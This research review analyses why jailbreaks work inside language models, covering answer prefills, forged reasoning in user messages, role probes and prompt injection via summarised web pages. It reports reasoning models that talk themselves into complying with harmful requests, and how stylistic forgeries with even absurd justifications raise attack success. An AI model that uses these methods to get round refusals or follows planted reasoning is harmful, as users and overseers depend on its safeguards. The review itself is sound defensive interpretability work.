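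The probe is sensitive to phrasing in general, though. It averaged 0.97 on harmful requests from the benchmark used in its training, but only 0.49 on harmful requests from another benchmark. The high scores in the table therefore apply to requests styled like those in the training benchmark.

Nearly every request succeeded under the full prefill, so that experiment can't show whether a stronger harm signal makes refusal more likely. Kwon therefore tried a weaker, noncommittal opening on 70 harmful requests. The model refused 41 and answered 29. When a refused request was paired with an answered one, the harm probe scored the refused one higher 63% of the time at layer 12 and 72% at the best layer. Request length and the number of alarming words distinguished refused from answered requests no better than guessing.

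This is modest evidence that the harm signal still has an effect when the prefill is weak. With so few requests, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so the 63% is only about two standard errors above chance. The 72% comes from the best of many layers, so it is inflated.

A similar split can occur without a prefill. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examined verbal readouts of a medical model's internal state. Safety concerns appeared while the model was reading 11 of the 14 requests it later refused, and none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of refusal appeared for only five of the 14 at that stage, but for all 14 once the model began to respond. For six other requests that the model complied with, the readouts showed similar safety concerns, but no refusal ever formed. The samples are small, but the results agree with Kwon's finding that a model can register harm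 without refusing.

### Adding the harm signal back

To test whether the harm signal influences refusal, Kwon left the prefill in place and added the harm direction to Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations at layer 12, both on the attacker's opening words and on the words the model generated after them. Refusal rose from at most 7% to 48%.

Part of this increase had nothing to do with harm. Kwon repeated the experiment with 24 random directions of the same size, at right angles to the harm direction. They restored refusal 14% of the time on average, but results ranged from 0% to 60%, and at least one random direction restored refusal more often than the harm direction did. The harm direction still outperformed the random average when Kwon computed it from one set of requests and tested it on another, with 42% refusal compared with 13% for random directions.

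The random controls matter because any large enough disturbance at the start of the answer broke the continuation, and the model fell back on refusing. Replacing the model's whole internal state at that point with the average state for harmful requests restored refusal to 100%, but this was misleading because the average state for harmless requests did the same.

Adding only the harm direction was more selective. With the prefill, it produced refusals on 48% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones. When Kwon added the direction everywhere, including over the request, refusals of harmless requests rose to 40%, probably because the request then registered as harmful.

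The harm signal therefore has some causal influence on refusal, even after the attacker has written the start of the answer. This influence is partial, and a richer change that copies the model's refusing state restores more refusal. The effect also depends on where the signal is added. In a smaller run, adding the harm direction only to the model's own early words restored refusal at most 3% of the time, compared with 57% when it was also added to the attacker's words.

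At the start of the answer, the projection onto the harm direction was 2.80 without the attacker's prefill and 0.22 with it. This drop doesn't establish that the model has stopped registering the request as harmful, because an unrelated, harmless opening after the same harmful requests lowered the projection even further, to −0.82. The projection at a token depends heavily on the content of that token and its neighbours, so a low value inside supplied text may only mean that the text itself is harmless.

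### Continuation or suppression?

A prefill could defeat refusal in two ways. It might suppress the safety behaviour learned in training, for example by triggering components that block the harm signal. Or the model might simply continue the prefill as it would any other text, and the most likely continuation of an affirmative opening is an answer.

To see how the attacker-written prefill continues to influence the model, Kwon cut the attention that the model's early generated tokens gave to it. This sets A_ij to zero whenever i is an early generated token and j is a prefill token, and the remaining weights increase so that they still add up to 1. The prefill normally received about 8% of the early tokens' attention. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other tokens in the prompt.

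| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat model, with prefill | Refusal | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Attention intact | 3% | 51% |
| Attention to the prefill cut | 24% | 18% |
| Equal attention to other tokens cut | 1% | 50% |

The model's dependence on the prefill is therefore specific to those words, but the result fits both explanations. Cutting the attention might have lifted a block on the model's safety behaviour, or it might have removed the opening the model was continuing.

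Kwon then ran the same test on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has had no safety training and so has no learned refusal to suppress. Cutting attention to the prefill reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. The 7-billion-parameter base model gave similar results, with a fall from 68% to 30% and a control value of 66%. These results suggest that the prefill does more than suppress safety behaviour, since otherwise cutting attention to it should have made little difference to the base models' output.

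Kwon concludes that the prefill controls the model's output mostly through ordinary text continuation. The chat and base models differ mainly in what happens when that control is broken, as the chat model sometimes refuses while the base model's output degrades. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) also traces a related attack to a conflict between the model's tendency to continue text and its safety training.

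Any language model depends on the words just before the ones it is writing, so cutting its access to them should disrupt almost any continuation. The base-model control is good evidence that this ordinary dependence is enough to explain the fall in harmful content without a special suppression mechanism, although the chat model could still have one.

Kwon tested whether safety training adds a pull towards refusal by tracking which words gained probability when cutting attention made the compliant continuation less likely. In the chat model, refusal words gained about 24% of the probability that the compliant words lost, compared with 3% in the base model. Safety training therefore does add a pull towards refusal, though it is small in absolute terms. The measurement doesn't show whether the prefill had been suppressing this pull or whether refusal is just the chat model's next most likely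 response.

Cutting the attention restored refusal less reliably than it removed harmful content. Most attacked responses remained non-refusals after the cut, partly because it comes slightly too late to affect the first generated word, which the model computes from the last token of the prefill. That word and the ones that follow then become part of the text that the model continues. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the cut didn't raise the refusal rate (20%, against 24% with attention intact), although it eliminated the harmful content that Kwon's automated scorer could detect.

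### When the attack changes the request

Attacks that rewrite or surround the request, including forged reasoning in a user message, can lower either signal before the model writes anything.

Chua and colleagues compared three kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B: surrounding the request with a fictional persona, rewording it, and disguising it as code. They measured harm at the last token of the instruction and refusal just after it. They also built a second pair of directions from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the answer. In this pair, the harm direction is the difference between harmful and harmless answers, and the refusal direction is the difference between refusals and harmful answers.

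| Kind of attack | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | High | Suppressed | High |
| Rewording | Below the level for harmless requests | Active | High |
| Code | Close to the level for harmless requests | Close to the level for harmless requests | Moderate |

Only the persona attack resembles a prefill, with a strong harm signal and no refusal. In the other two attacks, the model seems not to register the harm when it reads the request. Chua and colleagues conclude that it registers the harm later, while producing the harmful answer. The overall pattern was similar in Qwen2.5-7B, but persona and reworded requests kept more of both the harm and refusal signals.

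The late recovery is hard to interpret. The readings depend on the content of the tokens, as Kwon's harmless opening showed, and harmful answers contain harmful words. A high harm reading during the answer may reflect those words more than any renewed judgement about the request. The researchers also took each reading at the token where the signal peaked for that kind of input, which favours high values.

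The refusal readings are even less clear. Persona and reworded requests both produced a strong refusal signal while the model was complying. Chua and colleagues suggest that this signal comes too late to stop the model from complying. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer-side harm and refusal directions have a cosine of 0.69 in a late layer, so a high refusal reading there could largely reflect the harm signal. This explanation is weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, where the cosine was 0.27. Rewording also left the refusal signal active even before the answer, yet the attacks succeeded, so refusal must involve more than the measured signal.

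Yin and colleagues studied individual attention heads in two Llama chat models. They started with about 10,000 attack attempts and kept the pairs of original and attacked requests in which the model refused the original but complied with the attacked version. This left 176 pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B. They then measured how much each head's output at the end of the instruction contributed to the refusal direction.

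About 20 attention heads in each model, most of them in the first four layers, normally contributed to refusal but became much less active under attack. A similar number, mainly in layers 5 to 12, became more active. In a token-by-token breakdown of these changes, the words of the original request had similar effects on both groups. The words the attacker had added lowered activity in the early heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised it in the middle ones by about the same amount.

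Yin and colleagues selected heads that changed under attack and sorted them by the direction of the change, so the two groups are partly a result of the method. Their intervention is stronger evidence, because suppressing the early heads on plain harmful requests raised the attack success rate from about 0% to 99.5% in Llama-3-8B and 83.7% in Llama-2-7B. Suppressing the same number of random heads gave rates of 4.0% and 10.2%. A loss of activity in these few heads is therefore enough to defeat refusal, although real attacks may also work in other ways.

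Yin and colleagues call the activity that survives in the middle layers "robust harmful features", which slightly overstates its robustness. The attacks weakened it considerably, to an average of 72% of its normal level for harmful requests in Llama-3-8B and 56% in Llama-2-7B. The researchers also measured activity along a refusal direction computed from harmful and harmless requests, and this direction may mix harm with refusal. Suppressing the heads that became more active lowered the remaining activity by only 14% to 18%, so other parts of the model must help sustain it.

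These results make it harder to predict what forged reasoning does to the harm signal. The signal might remain, as it does under a persona attack, or mostly disappear, as it does when the request is disguised as code.

### How far this extends to reasoning text

Kwon's main experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters that did not write reasoning before answering. The causal-masking argument also applies to reasoning models, since they are transformers too, but applying the rest of Kwon's account to prefilled reasoning is an inference. Unlike an answer prefill, prefilled reasoning can contain an argument that the request is acceptable, which might affect the harm signal as well as the continuation.

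Reasoning models form signals of harm and refusal before they start reasoning. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found that the harm signal over the prompt develops across the layers of Qwen3-8B in much the same way whether reasoning is on or off, which is expected because the model and the request are the same. In four reasoning models, Ri and colleagues found that the signal predicting refusal is weak over most of the prompt and rises sharply near its end. Prefilled reasoning leaves these early signals in place.

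Measuring whether the model registers harm is harder after the attacker's text, because the readings depend on wording. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids this problem by inserting the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer and taking the reading there. These tokens are always the same, so differences between readings must come from the preceding text.

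Probes at the inserted tokens distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy, while probes at the last generated token were consistently less accurate. These results held for several model families, including GPT-OSS and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model.

After long harmful prefills, models almost never refused when they continued the text directly, but most of the well-aligned models refused more than 95% of the time when they continued from the inserted tokens. The models still had the information they needed to refuse, and they used it once they were no longer directly continuing the harmful text. This fits Kwon's account well.

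The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model refused less reliably after the insertion, even though its probe still detected harm almost perfectly. A reasoning model can therefore also carry a detectable harm signal without refusing. But the prefills in this study were harmful answers, which gave the probes plenty of harmful text to detect. Supplied reasoning that presents a request as innocent would give them much less.

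*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) comes closest to testing that case, although the model wrote the reasoning itself. The study's main model was s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to reason on 1,000 science, mathematics and puzzle examples. It often identified a request as harmful, then made up an innocent purpose for it and complied. The researchers measured the model's activations before and after the sentences that introduced this purpose, along one direction for perceived harm and another for compliance.

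In 102 hand-labelled cases, the harm reading fell by an average of 2.9 and the compliance reading rose by 3.1 after a sentence that offered an excuse. For comparison, the researchers went back to the point just before that sentence and had the model write a different one that offered no excuse. The readings then barely changed (0.1 for harm and −0.2 for compliance). The preceding text was the same in both versions, so the sentence itself caused the difference.

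A sentence about an innocent purpose could still produce a low harm reading at its last token because of its wording, regardless of how the model judges the request. The researchers therefore added the harm direction back immediately after the sentence. Without this addition, the model gave a full harmful answer about 90% of the time, and it refused more often as they added more of the direction. The fall in the harm signal therefore probably contributes to compliance. Some of the increase in refusals might come simply from disturbing the model's activations, since even random directions restored some refusals in Kwon's experiment.

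These findings are consistent with Kwon's because the harm signal over the request stays fixed, while the signal at the end of a later sentence can drop. The model's next words depend on both. s1.1-7B and the similar models in the study also retained the information about harm. When the researchers asked them directly whether the same kinds of request were safe, the models classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe.

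*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in some poorly aligned reasoning models, the measured refusal signal stays high through most of the reasoning and drops only at the last few tokens before the answer.

None of these experiments measured the harm signal after reasoning written by an attacker. A direct test would place a false justification in the model's reasoning section, read the signal at a fixed token just after it, and compare that reading with one taken after neutral reasoning of the same length. If the signal fell after the justification but not after the neutral reasoning, the justification would be changing how the model represents the request. If the signal stayed high and the model still complied, the better explanation would be that the model was simply continuing the text written for it.

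## How does a model tell its own reasoning from someone else's text?

A language model has to infer who wrote each token from the text and the role tags around it. Only the chat software can insert the real tags, and it turns any imitation inside a message into ordinary text. If models relied on the real tags alone, they would treat forged reasoning in a user message as the user's writing.

Models seem to rely heavily on style to tell their own reasoning from other text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the internal signal marking text as the model's own reasoning barely changed when the reasoning tags were removed or replaced with user tags. This is good evidence that style can outweigh tags, though other experiments indicate that real tags still change what models do.

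### When tags and style agree

Prefilled reasoning gives a model few clues that somebody else wrote it. The text sits inside real reasoning tags and usually reads like reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four large open models could tell. They gave the models academic and mathematics questions and altered the reasoning for a random half of the questions, for example by deleting its second half or replacing it with another model's reasoning on the same question. Then they asked the models whether anyone had changed the reasoning.

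Even when warned that tampering was possible, the models were usually only slightly more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing. In early tests without the warning, they did no better than chance. They were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own, which suggests that they notice odd content rather than an unfamiliar voice. When told that one step had changed and how, they located an irrelevant inserted step in 43% to 90% of cases on one set of questions, but almost never located a reworded or deleted step.

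These were ordinary questions, and a model might more easily notice a false justification for a harmful request. Napa and colleagues cite informal tests in which models noticed edits more often when the edits contradicted instructions or affected a decision. A model might also detect a change internally without reporting it.

Forged reasoning reads like the model's own reasoning, but the real tags mark it as a user message or tool output. Ye and colleagues built role probes to measure which of these conflicting cues, style or tags, has more influence on the model's activations.

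### How role probes work

In ordinary conversations, text in reasoning tags usually reads like reasoning, and text in user tags reads like a request. A probe trained on these conversations could therefore be relying on the tags or the style, and nobody could tell which. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the text the same and changing only the tags.

Each model's dataset uses 250 passages of web text. Each passage is wrapped separately in the tags for five roles (system, user, reasoning, answer and tool output), which gives 1,250 sequences of about 1,024 tokens each. Because every passage appears once in every role, its subject and style don't help predict the correct label.

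In many reasoning models, the final answer has to follow a reasoning section, so answer text sits later in the sequence. The researchers added random filler before the text in the other roles to keep the probes from learning this difference in position. They also left out the tag tokens themselves, so a probe had to rely on a tag's effect on the words that follow it.

For each layer, they trained a classifier that converts the residual stream h of a single token into a probability for each role:

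P(role r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

Each role's score is w_r · h + b_r, where training sets the weights w_r and the constant b_r. Dividing by the sum over all roles s makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the score for reasoning is 2 points higher than for user text, reasoning is about 7.4 times as probable.

CoTness is the probability the probe assigns to a token having the reasoning role. Userness, Toolness, Assistantness and Systemness are the probe's equivalent probabilities for user text, tool output, answers and system text. A CoTness of 85% means that the token's activation resembles those of web text in reasoning tags much more than those of web text in other tags, not that the model is 85% sure the token is reasoning.

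### One conversation with three sets of tags

Ye and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B hold a short conversation about growing tomatoes. They then ran the transcript through the model with the correct tags, with no tags, and with user tags around the whole conversation. For each version, they averaged the middle-layer readings over the tokens from each original source.

| Original text and reading | Correct tags | No tags | User tags around everything |
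|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User messages: Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Answers: Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

With the correct tags, user messages had a CoTness of only 3% and answers 5%. The probes therefore work on real dialogue, although they were trained only on web text. This column can't show whether they respond to the tags or the style, because the two match.

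Removing the tags lowered the CoTness of the reasoning text only slightly, from 85% to 83% (82% in the paper's appendix). Inside user tags, the same text had a CoTness of 85% and a Userness of just 2%.

Ye and colleagues conclude that style and tags affect the same internal feature, and that style has the stronger influence when the two conflict. They argue that because the probes learned only how tags change activations, a reasoning-like style that produces the same probe reading without tags must change the activations in a similar way.

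"Style" is a broad term here that can include position and spacing. The transcript kept its order, so a passage that discusses a question may look like reasoning partly because it comes right after the question. In GPT-OSS-20B's format, reasoning begins directly after a tag, so its first word has no space before it, and the model has a separate token for the word in that form. Ye and colleagues found that one common opening word strongly raised CoTness without the space but not with it. Some of what looks like style may therefore be a pattern in the training data that comes from the tags.

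### Other models and other cues

To see whether the pattern was general, Ye and colleagues tested 200 conversations on four models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. They took the human messages from two public datasets and had each model write its own replies. This time they used tool tags as the false tags, imitating a web page or document whose text reads like a user's request.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
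|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness inside tool tags stayed between 76% and 88%. If tags determined how the models read text, it would have been close to 0%, and Toolness close to 100%. The models' own answers kept an Assistantness of 85% to 98% inside tool tags, and the pattern was similar from the early layers to the late ones.

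The tags did have some effect, though, and it is larger than percentages near 100 make it look. In GPT-OSS-20B, the tool tags lowered Userness from 99.7% to 87.6%, which cut the odds from about 330:1 to about 7:1, a factor of nearly 50. In the other three models, the factor was between 1.3 and 2. These figures are rough because they come from averages over many tokens. Ye and colleagues describe tags as "weak offsets" to the style signal, which fits those three models better than GPT-OSS-20B.

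The four-model test also covered only user messages and answers. For reasoning text in ordinary conversations, the evidence comparing tags with style comes from the tomato conversation. It is reasonable to expect the same pattern in other models, but the four-model test didn't measure it.

Position in the sequence is another cue, at least for the system role. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in. In GPT-OSS-20B, untagged text at the start had a Systemness approaching 100%, which fell almost steadily with position. The tagged system prompt had a Systemness of only about 5%. The probes could not have learned to link position with role from their training data, where every role occupied the same positions, so the model itself seems to represent early text as system text.

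The model's standard system prompt normally comes first, so a system tag in the middle of a conversation, as in this test, may be unfamiliar to it. The readings still had some predictive value in a more natural setting, with 160 prompts in which a system instruction and a user instruction conflicted. Given one conflict where the model followed the user's instruction and one where it didn't, the ratio of Systemness to Userness ranked the first higher 74% of the time, compared with 59% for a prediction based on the number of tokens.

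Work from outside the original team also offers some support. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the probes to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and measured the Systemness of instructions that an attacker had planted in documents. Instructions that the model obeyed scored higher on Systemness than harmless text about 80% to 82% of the time, while those it did not obey scored higher 63% of the time for Qwen and 76% for Gemma. Successful and unsuccessful attacks may also have differed in wording or length, so this is only a correlation. Ye and colleagues report a similar link between CoTness and the success of forged reasoning.

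### Is there a separate tag signal?

The measurements don't establish that style and tags feed one feature. Ye and colleagues qualify this claim in a footnote, describing the features as the same "up to overlapping linear projections". Style and tags both change the probe's reading, but they could do so along different directions.

An example with two numbers per token shows how a probe could miss this. Suppose that reasoning tags add (1, 0) to a token's activation, user tags add (−1, 0), and a reasoning-like style adds (3, 4). On neutral web text only the tags vary, so the probe learns to use only the first number. Reasoning-style text then has an activation of (4, 4) in reasoning tags and (2, 4) in user tags. The first number is positive in both cases, so the probe classifies both as reasoning.

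The direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to the style direction. The same two activations have projections of 0.8 and −0.8 along it, so the tag is still perfectly readable and later layers could use it. Researchers could look for such a direction in a real model by training a probe on reasoning-style text in both kinds of tag. The neutral passages in Ye and colleagues' training set did not train their probes to ignore style.

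Information about the source might also sit at tokens that the role probes don't read. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) probed the last token before the model acts. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the same commands either as instructions to carry out or as material to summarise, with and without quotation marks. Their probes scored an instruction above a piece of material about 92% of the time, even when quotation marks were paired with the opposite role from the one in training. A classifier given only features such as length and punctuation did no better than guessing.

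All of those prompts were user messages, so the role tags never varied. The result shows that a model can hold information about a command's status outside the command's tokens, but it doesn't show that the information comes from the tags. The direction may also carry more than status. When Yu and colleagues copied the value along it from one genuine request to another, Qwen2.5-7B switched to the first request's tool in 82% to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22, even though both requests were instructions.

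A probe may also detect something the model doesn't use. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that separated three kinds of reasoning perfectly, but only because the tasks had different formats. Causal experiments found no functional link between that separation and the model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues removed the most obvious version of this problem by using identical passages. They support their role readings by showing that the readings predict behaviour, not by testing whether steering along a role direction changes it.

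### Do real tags change what models do?

A more direct test is to keep the words fixed, change the tag and see how the model behaves. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) ran this test on 14 open models in *Position, Role or Label?*, including both GPT-OSS models that Ye and colleagues probed. They gave each model conflicting instructions about harmless tasks, such as where to save a file, and recorded which instruction it followed.

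When an operator's instruction came last, the GPT-OSS models followed it about 88% of the time if it was in a real developer message, the format's place for operator instructions. They followed it 54% to 63% of the time if the same words were in a user message with a written label. These figures exclude replies that followed neither instruction. The real tag clearly matters here, even in a model whose probe readings mostly follow style.

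Tags did not always work as developers intend. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, all 14 models were less likely to follow an operator's instruction that came first when it was in the real system or developer message than when it was in a labelled user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. Some of it may come from the tool definitions, which the chat software also places in the system or developer message.

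Tags also influence some models more than others. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models and found that some gave extra weight to instructions in the system message, some gave them less weight than expected, and others were hardly affected by where an instruction appeared. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in only 10% of conflicts. Steering along a direction at layer 12 raised its genuine compliance with the system instruction from 13% to 53%, so the model had information about the conflict that it could use but normally did not.

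Zeng (2025) found in *Who is In Charge?* that conflicts between system and user instructions occupy a different part of activation space from conflicts over social cues, such as appeals to authority. This suggests that wording and tags do not always feed a single signal.

None of these experiments tested reasoning tags, so they provide only indirect evidence about forged reasoning. Most of their instructions were also short and plain. A tag may have more influence when the style of the text doesn't strongly indicate its source, which would be consistent with the probe results.

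### Why reasoning tags matter more in some models

*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, University of Texas, 2026) found that adding reasoning tags to the same attack text raised its success rate severalfold on some models but not on others. With the tags, the rate rose from 3.8% to 13.4% on GLM-5.3-Flash but fell slightly, from 11.8% to 10.6%, on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

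The two results appear to conflict, but the studies tested different kinds of tags. Ye and colleagues varied the real tags that chat software inserts, and these hardly affected the CoTness of the tomato conversation. The tags in the Texas study were part of the attacker's text. If the software treated them as ordinary text, they were one more cue that an attacker can forge. Ye and colleagues had already found that such cues can work, since a written statement that some text came from the user raised its Userness. The Texas result is therefore compatible with their claim that forgeable cues outweigh real tags, but it counts against the stronger idea that style alone determines what every model treats as its own reasoning.

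Models may also differ in the cues they use. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) asked models who had sent a particular passage in conversations where only the content or only the structure (the formatting and markers around the text) was misleading. Every model was often wrong in both cases, but some were more sensitive to structure and others to content.

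Edelman and colleagues trace this to training. Finding the real tag before a passage is simple enough for a two-layer transformer. But in normal training data, content and formatting that can be imitated identify the source almost as well as the real tags do, so training puts little pressure on a model to learn the reliable method. In a small simulation, their model relied on content at first. Training it to resist misleading content then made it more susceptible to misleading structure.

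Different training could therefore have made GLM-5.3-Flash more responsive to tags than Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. This is plausible but untested. Ye and colleagues did not probe any of the models in the Texas study.

Measuring CoTness in the Texas models on the same text with and without the added tags would help settle the question. If the tags raised CoTness in GLM-5.3-Flash but not in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, both sets of results would fit a single role feature that tags affect more in some models than in others. If the tags changed GLM-5.3-Flash's behaviour but not its CoTness, the probes would probably be missing a separate tag signal. Researchers could then steer along the reasoning direction, without changing the text or tags, to test whether the role reading itself affects the model's behaviour.

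## Why does a false justification count for more as reasoning than as a user's argument?

Forged reasoning has a user or tool tag, but models represent it much as they represent their own reasoning. Ye and colleagues argue that this similarity is why it overrides refusal. On their account, a model checks a user's claims but acts on conclusions it represents as its own, so even a bad argument can succeed if it reads like the model's reasoning.

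In experiments, rewriting a false justification in ordinary prose removes most of its effect, so style clearly matters. There is less evidence that style works by changing the apparent source of the text, because rewriting changes other things too, and attempts to change the role signal directly have been inconclusive.

### The trust argument

Reasoning saves work only if later steps can use earlier results. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20 steps. If it relies on its earlier results, it does 20 steps. If it rederived every earlier result before each new step, it would do 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps. In their online write-up, Ye and colleagues say that reasoning would be useless if the model had to derive the same conclusions again.

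A model has good reason to act on the conclusions in its own reasoning, but a user's message may contain errors or attempts at manipulation. If the model mistakes part of that message for its own reasoning, a claim there that the request is acceptable looks like a conclusion it has already reached.

Experiments on ordinary errors support the idea that models accept their own text more readily. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right result:

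Blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's answer) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not write out reasoning. At that average, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in user messages would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own answers.

Reasoning models check their work more often, but the checks can be narrow. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on mathematics, science and coding questions. When asked whether a piece of reasoning matched a question, the larger models almost always recognized reasoning about a different question. But placing such reasoning in a model's own reasoning section sharply reduced its accuracy on the original question.

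In 28 of 30 of these failures examined from the 70-billion-parameter model, the model continued the irrelevant line of thought. It checked its work at least once in 29 of the 30, but it checked steps within the wrong problem without detecting that the problem itself was wrong. A forged justification could exploit the same weakness if the model checks what follows from a premise without checking the premise.

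This trust depends partly on training. In Tsui's work, fine-tuning on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. Ye and colleagues report that the newest closed models mostly resist forged reasoning, apparently because they have learned to discount text that reads like reasoning. They see a drawback in this defence, since a model that cannot tell forged reasoning from its own has to discount both, which makes its written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it will do.

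If the trust argument is right, the quality of the justification in forged reasoning should matter little, and the same justification should lose most of its effect when it no longer reads like reasoning.

### Plausible and absurd justifications

Ye and colleagues tested both predictions on six OpenAI models: the two GPT-OSS models, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. They used the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, and another language model wrote forged reasoning for each. The models gave harmful answers to at most 4% of the plain requests. With forged reasoning, the attack success rate averaged about 60%. The rate exceeded 80% for the GPT-OSS models and o4-mini, and ranged from 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 models.

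The researchers then replaced the justifications with absurd ones, which made permission depend on irrelevant facts such as the colour of the user's shirt. The absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones, and did slightly better in some models.

This is good evidence that the quality of the stated reason hardly matters. If the models had been evaluating the argument, an absurd one should have done much worse. But both versions cited a made-up rule and concluded that the request was allowed, so the models may have been relying on that rule or that conclusion.

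### The same argument in ordinary prose

To test the effect of style, Ye and colleagues had a language model rewrite each forged justification in more ordinary language while keeping its content. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, with substantial drops in all six models.

The rewritten version is the closest thing in these experiments to a user's argument. It makes the same case for the same request as the original forgery, in the same place in the user's message and under the same tags. But GPT-OSS-20B represented it mostly as user text, with an average Userness of 63%, compared with 3% for the original. The gap between 61% and 10% therefore approximates how much more a justification counts when a model reads it as reasoning than when it reads it as a user's claim.

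The rewritten text only approximates a user's argument, because the rewriting changed more than the apparent source. The researchers asked for less repetition and less unusual terminology, so some versions may have lost emphasis or official-sounding language that made the original effective. A real user would also probably write in the first person and address the model directly, which the rewritten text may not have done.

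The two experiments also leave one combination untested:

| Style of the justification | Plausible reason | Absurd reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning style | 63% | 60% |
| Ordinary prose | 10% | Not reported |

The missing figure matters because Ye and colleagues argue that models scrutinise a user's claims but not their own conclusions. If so, a plausible reason should succeed more often than an absurd one in ordinary prose. If both succeeded about 10% of the time, the quality of the argument would make no difference in either style. Style would still affect the success rate, but not by stopping the models from scrutinising the reasons.

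### CoTness as a predictor of success

If forged reasoning works because a model treats it as its own, attacks with higher CoTness should succeed more often. Ye and colleagues measured CoTness in GPT-OSS-20B for all 313 forgeries and their rewritten versions. The forgeries averaged 79% and the rewritten versions 29%. The forgeries even scored higher than the model's genuine reasoning, at 68%, and the researchers suggest this is because forgeries contain the typical features of reasoning more densely.

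Readings were low at the start of a forged passage and rose as it went on, so the model's representation seems to change only after a certain amount of reasoning-like text.

The researchers then grouped all 626 attempts by CoTness. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. They measured CoTness before the model generated anything, so the outcome could not have affected the measurement.

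This trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because half of the attempts were forgeries and half were rewritten versions. Suppose every forgery had a 90% chance of success and every rewritten version a 9% chance, whatever its CoTness. The group with the lowest CoTness would consist almost entirely of rewritten versions, and the group with the highest almost entirely of forgeries. Attempts in a middle group with equal numbers of each would succeed 49.5% of the time. The success rate would rise steadily with CoTness even though CoTness made no difference within either kind of text.

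Owain Mogford, who tests the security of AI systems by attacking them, repeated the work on GPT-OSS-20B and found that CoTness no longer predicted success once the style was fixed. But Mogford used only 16 harmful requests, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. In an online reply, Charles Ye suggested that CoTness varies too little within one style to show the relationship.

Partial rewrites give a better picture, since they produce readings between the two extremes. In an appendix, Ye and colleagues changed one feature of the style at a time:

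| Change to the forgery | CoTness | Success rate | Success lost per point of CoTness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% | – |
| Pronouns | 75% | 58% | 0.8 |
| One typical two-word phrase | 65% | 42% | 1.4 |
| Five typical two-word phrases | 60% | 42% | 1.0 |
| Sentence structure | 42% | 26% | 0.9 |
| Everything | 20% | 10% | 0.9 |

The last column gives the fall in success divided by the fall in CoTness. These ratios are fairly similar, though they could differ widely if each feature affected compliance in its own way. This suggests that the features work through something they share, which could be the model's representation of the text as its own reasoning or the text's general resemblance to reasoning, whatever its source.

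The exact ratios are unreliable. The appendix attributes the results to GPT-OSS-20B, but the success rates of 61% and 10% match the six-model averages, and GPT-OSS-20B exceeded 80% in the main experiment. The appendix also gives a CoTness of 20% for fully rewritten text, compared with 29% in the main results.

### A cleaner test with commands

In a related experiment on the user role, Ye and colleagues placed the same attacker's command in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They varied only the text around the command, including plain statements about who had written it. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack's success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

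They also fitted a model that predicts the probability of success, p, from the command's Userness, U, on a scale from 0 to 1:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01 U + c

The number c depends on the role claimed for the command in the surrounding text. It is 0.84 for the user role, −0.64 for tool output and 0 for the assistant. For a command described as tool output, increasing Userness from 0.1 to 0.4 raises the predicted success rate from about 10% to 40%. Userness therefore predicts success even among commands with the same claimed role.

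charlescye defends the causal claim by comparing this design to what economists call an instrumental variable. The researchers could not change the model's role representation directly, so they changed something that affects it and watched the outcome. The method works only if the surrounding text affects compliance through the role representation and by no other route. Ye argues that any other factor fitting the results would have to be role identity or a part of it.

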